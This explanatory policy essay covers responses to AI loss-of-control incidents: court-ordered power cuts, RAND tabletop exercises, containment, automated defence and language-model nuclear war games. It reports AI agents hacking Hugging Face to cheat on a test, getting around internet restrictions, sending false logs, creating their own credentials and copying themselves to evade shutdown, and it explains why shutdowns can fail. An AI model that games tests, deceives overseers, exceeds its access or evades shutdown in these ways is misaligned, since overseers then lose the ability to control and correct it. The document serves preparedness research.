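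In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also sends the firm false logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did some of these things in milder form.

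If the companies involved do not shut down an AI voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is a court order. Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine such an order, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. A generator with 48 hours of fuel would add two days to carrying out the order, even if the utility cut the line at once.

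The main obstacle is legal. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the rules for the grid do not account for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or for events inside a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the AI agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

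Colgan and his co-authors analyze only agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. For example, if an agent starts at one site and the number of sites doubles every three days, an order that takes two days to obtain would have to cover one or two sites, while one that takes a month would have to cover about 1,000 (2¹⁰). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that powerful systems running across many computers can't be shut off by pulling a single plug.

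The study's conclusion covers only forced power cuts, and not every shutdown requires one. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, did not involve the grid. The gap appears when the company in charge is unwilling or unable to stop the system. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave much of that gap open because, as DW explains, it relies on the company to disable or throttle its own software, not on a physical switch. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

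In a real emergency, some officials would probably act before checking whether the law allowed it. But they would need help from a utility or a data centre operator, whose staff might refuse to disconnect a paying customer without a valid order. Even a short argument about liability could give the agent enough time to move.

### RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise

Legal analysis can show which powers officials lack, but not what they would try to do in a crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied this with tabletop exercises, in which a facilitator describes an emergency and the players discuss how they would respond.

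*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, each about two hours long, of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 players included 17 current or former government officials, among them former deputy secretaries, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one run were current or former officials, but only one of the 12 in another was. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator played the national security adviser.

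In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

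The players had trouble with several decisions:

| Decision | What held the players up | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| How to deal with China | They did not know whether China was behind the attack | Rapid attribution and a back channel to Beijing |
| What to shut down | They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether a selective shutdown was possible | A way to shut down chosen systems, worked out with the companies that make and run them |
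| How to fight the agents | They were unsure what would work, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons | Means of counterattack and rules for using them |
| What to ask of the public | They disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines | A plan for public messages |

The most consequential problem was identifying the attacker. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while also seeking its close cooperation.

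However, Hugging Face locked out its attackers a week before anyone knew whose agents they were. The RAND players also found "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure. So slow attribution may delay diplomacy and retaliation much more than it delays containment.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had by the second turn. They therefore prioritised preparing beforehand, with a team that could analyse AI systems quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan. Smith and colleagues present these as possible areas for investment. They also propose rerunning the scenario and giving players some of the tools they lacked, such as rapid attribution, to see which help.

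Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in a separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They report that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that AI companies' safety frameworks do not agree on how to escalate a risk. They want governments and developers to adopt a shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers specify who must be told about a warning and train staff to follow the procedure, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

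### Extremely costly or impossible to regain control

Shutting down an AI system may not end an incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before people switch systems back on. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart once the network returned. If so, responders might contain the system within an hour but need weeks to neutralise it.

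Gruetzemacher uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He argues that people need plans for containment, neutralisation and recovery in the first case, but that no response plan can help in the second, so all the useful work has to be done beforehand. Engineers could give people a physical means of shutting down power plants quickly, or build robots whose hardware refuses to act without cryptographic authorisation. Gruetzemacher thinks such measures could turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

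The boundary between the two cases is the point of no return, so a single incident could go from extremely difficult to impossible to reverse within days. During a crisis, officials would rarely know whether they had passed that point. This uncertainty hardly matters for measures that officials lose little by trying, but it matters a great deal for the most drastic measures on Gruetzemacher's list, such as shutting down critical power infrastructure. A shutdown could kill people who depend on medical equipment, and it would not restore control if the point of no return had passed.

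He also separates hostile AI systems from accidents, such as many systems interacting too fast for anyone to oversee. An accident may stop once the connection between the systems is broken, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers. A hostile system adapts, so he recommends planning increasingly severe measures for officials to authorise. The division is sensible, but someone must first work out which kind of incident is happening, and the July attack would have been hard to classify. The agents attacked Hugging Face deliberately, but they did it to cheat on a test, not to escape human control. Brief automatic isolation would suit either kind of incident and give investigators time to work out which it was.

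Gruetzemacher also proposes making society better able to withstand a shutdown, for instance with backup supplies of food, medicine and power. This could speed up the decision too, because under the earlier rule for false alarms, officials can act on weaker evidence when an unnecessary shutdown would do less harm. If missing a real threat would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown, officials should wait until the chance of a real threat exceeds 10%. If backups cut the harm of an unnecessary shutdown to a tenth, officials could act at about 1%, perhaps days earlier.

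He hopes that strong preparations would also deter a hostile AI by making a takeover harder to plan. But they might instead lead it to hide for longer or attack the backups first.

### What preparation can shorten

Better monitoring mainly shortens the time it takes to detect a problem. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a success at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. During tests of hacking skill, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour they had ended the runs and isolated the machines. OpenAI took much longer to stop its agents that month, but the institute had an easier job because it was stopping its own test and needed nobody's permission.

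The incident channel that the United States and China have announced could help with attribution by serving as the back channel the RAND players wanted, although officials would need to practise using it. Governments could also arrange in advance for AI companies to help identify an unknown agent, since the companies employ most of the experts.

The decision stage is shorter if everyone knows who decides. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended making the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks and preparing contingency plans so that policymakers could act faster. A named official also needs deputies. If three people were each independently available within the hour 90% of the time, at least one would be available 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). Their availability would not be independent if all three relied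 on a telephone network that the AI system had disabled.

Preparation therefore includes hardened communications. Players in one run of the RAND exercise pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A government that planned to coordinate its response by email and mobile phone might then be unable to coordinate, or might receive forged orders. Secure lines would help only if the utilities, data centres and foreign governments involved had them too.

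Rehearsing a shutdown can make it faster to carry out by exposing steps that do not work. Suppose a shutdown has five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going to plan. All five go to plan only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If rehearsals raise each step's chance to 99%, all five go to plan 95% of the time. A drill might also have revealed the model version that OpenAI overlooked in July.

A drill must also check that the system really stopped. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen acknowledges an order to stop while a second software agent keeps redirecting shipments. The article argues that defence programmes should show under stress that operators can withdraw every permission, with independent records to confirm it.

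According to Axios, OpenAI's stated goal goes beyond rehearsal to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not have to wait for a human decision.

All of this helps only if institutions, even after speeding up, can respond before the window closes. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers AI systems whose abilities increase very rapidly and suggests that faster ways to shut down servers or data centres "may be a minor palliative". That is a fair judgement where the window lasts minutes, but preparation would also be useful against less extreme incidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become normal in complex, tightly connected systems, though most would fall far short of catastrophe. Dealing with these accidents would give responders regular practice, although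 not against an opponent trying to defeat them.

### How far to trust an exercise

Exercises are good at revealing confusion. When the RAND players needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which isn't ordered by what to unplug first. The group included senior officials, who should have known of a better list if one was in common use. But a few specialists might have a plan that the players didn't know about. A finding about missing authority is stronger when a legal study supports it, as the Brown study does for power cuts.

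The same exercises provide almost no evidence about whether a real response would come in time. RAND's designers decided that a week would pass between the turns and that the agents would spread during it. Players received the second part of the scenario whatever they had recommended in the first, so they had no chance to stop the agents early. A much longer or shorter gap might have given them a very different impression of their chances. The designers also decided when players would learn who was responsible; in the July attack, attribution took about two days longer.

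The players also knew that nobody had died in Los Angeles. A person may suggest electromagnetic pulse weapons more readily in a conference room than in the White House, where the decision could destroy hospital equipment and end a career. Real officials might therefore take longer to decide. But fear can also cut arguments short, and officials would have large staffs and secret intelligence to draw on, so they might instead be faster than the players. RAND invited many of the players because they already worked on AI or were interested in it, so a real committee might start out knowing less about AI.

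Four runs are also too few to support statistics, and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between them. Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, on seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, somewhat supports the finding about attribution. In those games China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure, and players again struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response quickly enough to be useful. But RAND ran the same type of game in both cases, so the results would share any bias in the method.

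AI companies run exercises too. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through "a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The planning is largely private, so outsiders cannot tell how well the companies performed or whether they fixed what went wrong.

Exercises could produce better evidence if their designers measured more. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, security researcher Brian Donohue complains that many companies run exercises without a clear purpose and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Other practitioners in the article recommend setting success criteria beforehand, recording response times, and adding obstacles such as broken tools or a technology chief stuck in a lift. Designers who applied this advice to the RAND scenario would time how long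 the committee took to order a data centre offline, then repeat the game without the official who normally gives that order.

A live drill could go further by having an operator disconnect a working data centre, including its generators, and record how long the machines kept running. Organisers could also let a team of hackers play the AI and respond to each countermeasure, so that the defenders' early choices affected what happened next. The hackers would be limited to human speed, but an AI agent in a sealed copy of the network could play faster, if the organisers were confident they could contain it.

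## Whether keeping pace requires handing defence to AI

OpenAI's plan for fully autonomous shutdowns raises a dilemma. If only software can respond to a hostile AI system in time, people can either keep the decision and act too late, or hand it to another AI system and depend on that one. The defending system may also share the attacking system's faults, especially if the same company trained both with the same methods.

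Suppose people acting alone would be too late half the time. A sound defending AI would fail against 5% of attacks, but with probability q the defender shares the attacker's faults and always fails. Delegation then fails with probability

q + (1 − q) × 0.05

which is below 50% as long as q is below about 47%. On these invented numbers, even a rather untrustworthy defender does better than a slow committee. But a system with the power to shut down data centres can do worse than fail. If a faulty defender would do ten times as much harm as a late response, delegation is worthwhile only when q is below about 4.5%. Nobody knows q for a real system, so a good deal depends on how much power the defender needs.

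### Attacks that take seconds

The case for delegation is strongest in cyber defence, where supporters often cite a figure of 27 seconds. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) uses this figure to argue that no process can work if a person has to read an alert, evaluate it and withdraw access.

The 27-second figure comes from CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, and is the fastest "breakout time" it had observed. CrowdStrike defines breakout time as the time between an intruder's first access and its movement onto another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from about 48 the year before. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi call the 27-second movement "AI-enabled", but in its announcement CrowdStrike attributes only the general acceleration to AI, not that intrusion. CrowdStrike also sells automated defences, so it benefits when human responders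 look slow.

An analyst who needs five minutes to check an alert is far too late in the fastest case but has time to spare in the average one, provided that software raises the alert promptly. Hiring more analysts would not help in the fastest case. Against agents as fast as those at Hugging Face (one action every 22 seconds), 14 analysts working in parallel could review every action, but each verdict would still arrive five minutes after the action. But defenders can usually still recover after an intruder reaches a second machine. Hugging Face took more than two days to lock its intruders out and still recovered.

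An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that, on timing alone, some narrow areas of cyber defence already have to be handed to AI. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by security researchers, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. AI tools can now both find flaws and write repairs for them, but a person usually reviews each repair before it is installed, and attackers may need less time than the review takes.

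This is a good argument for automating repairs and the isolation of suspicious machines. For decades, antivirus software has quarantined files without asking. An administrator can usually reverse such measures within hours, and they require little of the power that would make a faulty defender so harmful. The same article warns against treating a repair to an isolated system like a lethal strike, and calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

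### What the human in the loop does

Military writers describe human involvement by a person's position relative to the decision loop. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the usual three terms.

| Arrangement | The person's job | If the person is slow | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each act | The system waits | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
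| On the loop | Watches and can interrupt | The system acts anyway | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Sets the rules beforehand | The system acts anyway | The five-second trading halt |

These terms describe the procedure on paper, which can differ from what the person approving each act actually does. According to the Cipher Brief article, reviewers must either repeat the AI's work, which loses most of the time it saved, or approve something they have not verified. Approval without verification adds delay but not much safety. The article's main example is the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that operators were under pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no time to assess.

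Experiments suggest that people check automated advice poorly even outside wartime. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, attributes this "automation bias" to overconfidence, which makes users less likely to look for errors. In a 1999 experiment that he cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed it, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

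Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a study that Mosier led. After a false automated warning of an engine fire, they shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present.

Training and incentives can reduce the problem. Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. In a small German experiment with 24 participants, those who saw the automation fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though not always carefully enough. Familiarity with AI has a more complicated effect. In an experiment Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and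 this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

The aids in these experiments made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone, and participants could have caught the mistakes by checking another instrument. An AI system trying to get a harmful act approved could choose which evidence its reviewer saw, so reviewers would probably miss more errors than participants did in the laboratory. Human approval still has some value because a hostile system would have to deceive someone to get it, but overseers should measure how often reviewers catch planted errors before relying on their approval.

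### When both sides delegate

An automated defence may face an automated opponent. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010. Suppose each side's software responds to the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. After 73 moves, the dispute is about a thousand times as intense (1.1⁷³ ≈ 1,050). That takes ten weeks at one move a day, which gives diplomats time to intervene, but little more than a minute at one move a second. If each response is instead 10% weaker than the last, the dispute fades about as quickly. In this model, whether the conflict grows depends on the rule each side follows, but faster exchanges leave people less time to correct a bad rule.

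Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, explains why the rules programmed into autonomous weapons might be bad ones. A general who reduces attacks may be signalling a willingness to negotiate, but weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat the reduction as an opening and attack harder. Laird also worries that leaders who fear losing a war at machine speed may strike first, before any autonomous weapons have been used.

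RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), to which Laird contributed, reports on a war game about such a conflict in East Asia. China faced the United States and its allies, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many decisions to AI but still had people aboard many of its vessels. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines to the front. The Sasakawa article recounts the main moves:

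1. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
2. China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
3. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
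4. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew out of range with some casualties. China declared victory.

When the game ended, the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. These moves suggest that misunderstanding was at least as important. The American players could not interpret a move that an AI had suggested, and attacking machines seemed low-risk until it led to people's deaths. The side that kept humans in charge escalated less, but it let China decide when to escalate. The outcome supports both fears about delegation, though a single game with imagined weapons cannot show how likely such an outcome is.

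To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. A government that visibly gives up control makes its threats more believable, because it can no longer easily back down. Governments could therefore be tempted to delegate even when they have plenty of time to decide.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

RAND's players were people imagining how machines would behave, but researchers have since used language models as players. An early example, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns.

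In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the model that had made the choice was told it was an accident.

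Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Payne scored the severity of actions on a scale up to 1,000, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

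| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its most severe action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% of games | Every game |

This matters for delegation because people would hand over a decision precisely when time was short. Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne concedes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

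In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a different explanation for the escalation. They describe a game in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute and the models set their own aims. The models found ways to avoid war, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to know which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and let models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

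If the goal is the cause, that would be partly reassuring, since people write the goals. It would also put a heavy burden on a person who only sets the rules and would not be there to correct the wording. An instruction to defeat an intruder might produce very different conduct from an instruction to contain it with as little damage as possible. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His games are a poor guide to how a model would defend a computer network, but they are better evidence that a model's restraint under one set of conditions may not carry over to another.

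### AI regulators and representatives

Some proposals would delegate government work to AI instead of combat. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) address regulation that lags behind technology by proposing that AI systems and institutions work from "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. While a list of preferences might record only that a town ranks safety above growth, a thick model would also include the town's reasons. An AI could then apply those reasons to unforeseen cases, and people could trace its decisions back to values they had endorsed.

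An AI regulator of this kind could apply publicly set values within seconds, while citizens and legislators revised those values at their own pace. For instance, a legislature might decide that no company's agents may enter another organisation's computers without permission and that hospital services must continue. An AI regulator could then suspend an offending agent for an hour, but leave hospital systems running, until a human official took over the case. AI representatives could likewise negotiate for a person or community, within limits that the person or community had set. This would extend Boyd's recommended division between a slow upper level and a fast lower one. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

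The first difficulty is that the regulator would have to interpret public values, which conflict, and decide in seconds which one prevails. If it also interpreted the limits of its own authority, the public would have set those limits in name only.

Another objection is that gradual delegation is itself a loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions can gradually stop serving people's interests even if no AI system rebels. If people handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they would keep about 35% after ten years (0.9¹⁰) and 10% after 22 years, though no single year's change would look dramatic.

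The usual argument for delegating to AI is that societies already delegate a great deal without losing control, but this holds only while taking the job back remains practical. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates and stay in control because they can change the law and appoint other people. Once nobody remembers how to run the power grid without the AI, withdrawing its authority might be so disruptive that people would in effect have lost control. Regular periods of operation without the AI would preserve the skills and show how much dependence had grown. They would also make the service slower and more expensive, so managers would be tempted to cancel them.

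### Defences that need no quick decision

The claim that defenders must delegate to AI assumes that someone or something must decide within seconds. Horowitz gives a reason from nuclear strategy to doubt this. A country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack and retaliate has less need to decide while the missiles are in the air. He therefore expects countries that are confident their forces would survive an attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. He also says there is too little evidence so far to test predictions about AI and nuclear stability.

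A hospital with offline backups is in a similar position. If it loses its network, it can keep treating patients while people take several days to decide what to do next, but only if the attack leaves the backups intact. The comparison is limited because surviving submarines also deter attacks by threatening punishment, and a hostile AI system may have nothing that people can credibly threaten.

Defenders can also make delay work in their favour. Waiting for human approval is dangerous when an attack continues in the meantime, but if the system blocks an unusual action until somebody approves it, the delay mostly inconveniences legitimate users. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway, not yet tested, that would permit, modify or block an AI system's routine requests within a tenth of a second and hold ambiguous ones for a person. It would protect only systems that agents must reach through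 it, and the agents at OpenAI repeatedly found ways around the restrictions on their internet access.

### AI that advises while humans decide

AI can speed up detection without making the decision. Horowitz points out that detecting a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. If software confirmed a launch in one minute instead of ten, leaders facing a missile with a 30-minute flight would have 29 minutes left instead of 20. But there have been no real nuclear missile attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones, which makes mistakes more likely.

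James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, thinks that even advisory AI would be fundamentally destabilising, because it would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. The experiments on automation bias partly support his view. His objection is strongest when the advice concerns an opponent's intentions, which leaders can't easily check, and weaker when the AI reports something that another instrument can confirm, such as a server sending large files to an unknown address. Advisory AI also doesn't shorten the decision itself, so it helps only if people can decide within the time it saves at other stages.

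### Slowing the other side

Defenders could also try to slow the attacker down. An agent that acts every 22 seconds takes about 164 actions an hour. If a network allowed each account ten administrator actions an hour, the agent would be about 16 times slower and a supervisor would have six minutes to consider each action. Hundreds of agents with separate accounts could evade such a limit, so the limit would have to cover the whole network. It would also slow legitimate administrators during an emergency.

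Slowing development gives people longer to prepare for each new generation of AI, though it does not slow the actions of existing AI agents. If time horizons doubled every year instead of every four months, they would grow twofold rather than eightfold while a legislature spent a year on a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 call for slower development, Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without waiting for its competitors.

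### The objection from rivalry

A rival may refuse to slow down. The Cipher Brief article warns that if an adversary lets machines make every decision, a side that insists on human control will lose. Anthropic used a similar argument about its competitors when it weakened its pledge to pause.

The strength of the objection depends on what each side wants. Suppose that pausing together is worth 3 to a country, pausing alone is worth −5, and racing is worth 0 whatever the rival does. The country should pause if the chance that its rival will also pause is above about 63%. If inspectors would catch cheating early, so that pausing alone was worth −1, a chance above 25% would be enough. Verification can therefore make a pause possible between countries that do not trust each other much. But if racing while the rival paused were worth 4 to a country, it would race however much it trusted the rival.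 A pause would then require some penalty for racing as well as better information. The three rival company heads who agreed with Amodei may well prefer a joint pause, although they give up little by agreeing in public.

Rivals also have selfish reasons for restraint. Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects American leaders to limit the use of autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. A country that is losing a war may not keep to such promises or limits.

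Some safety measures are worth taking even if rivals don't take them. Breaking Defense reports that expert players in a tabletop game about collisions between uncrewed vehicles, which CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected them or agreed and then broke them. The rules would still make an accidental conflict less likely. The same reasoning applies to a company that monitors its own AI agents, because monitoring protects it from their mistakes whatever its competitors do. It applies less well to a long pause in development, because the company that pauses gives up progress and a competitor may gain the lead.

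Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give rivals a forum to share information about such systems, so that an accident was less likely to look like an attack. These agreements can slow the development of a hostile AI system and help governments respond to it together, but the system would not be a party to them, and they would not limit how fast it acts once it has escaped.
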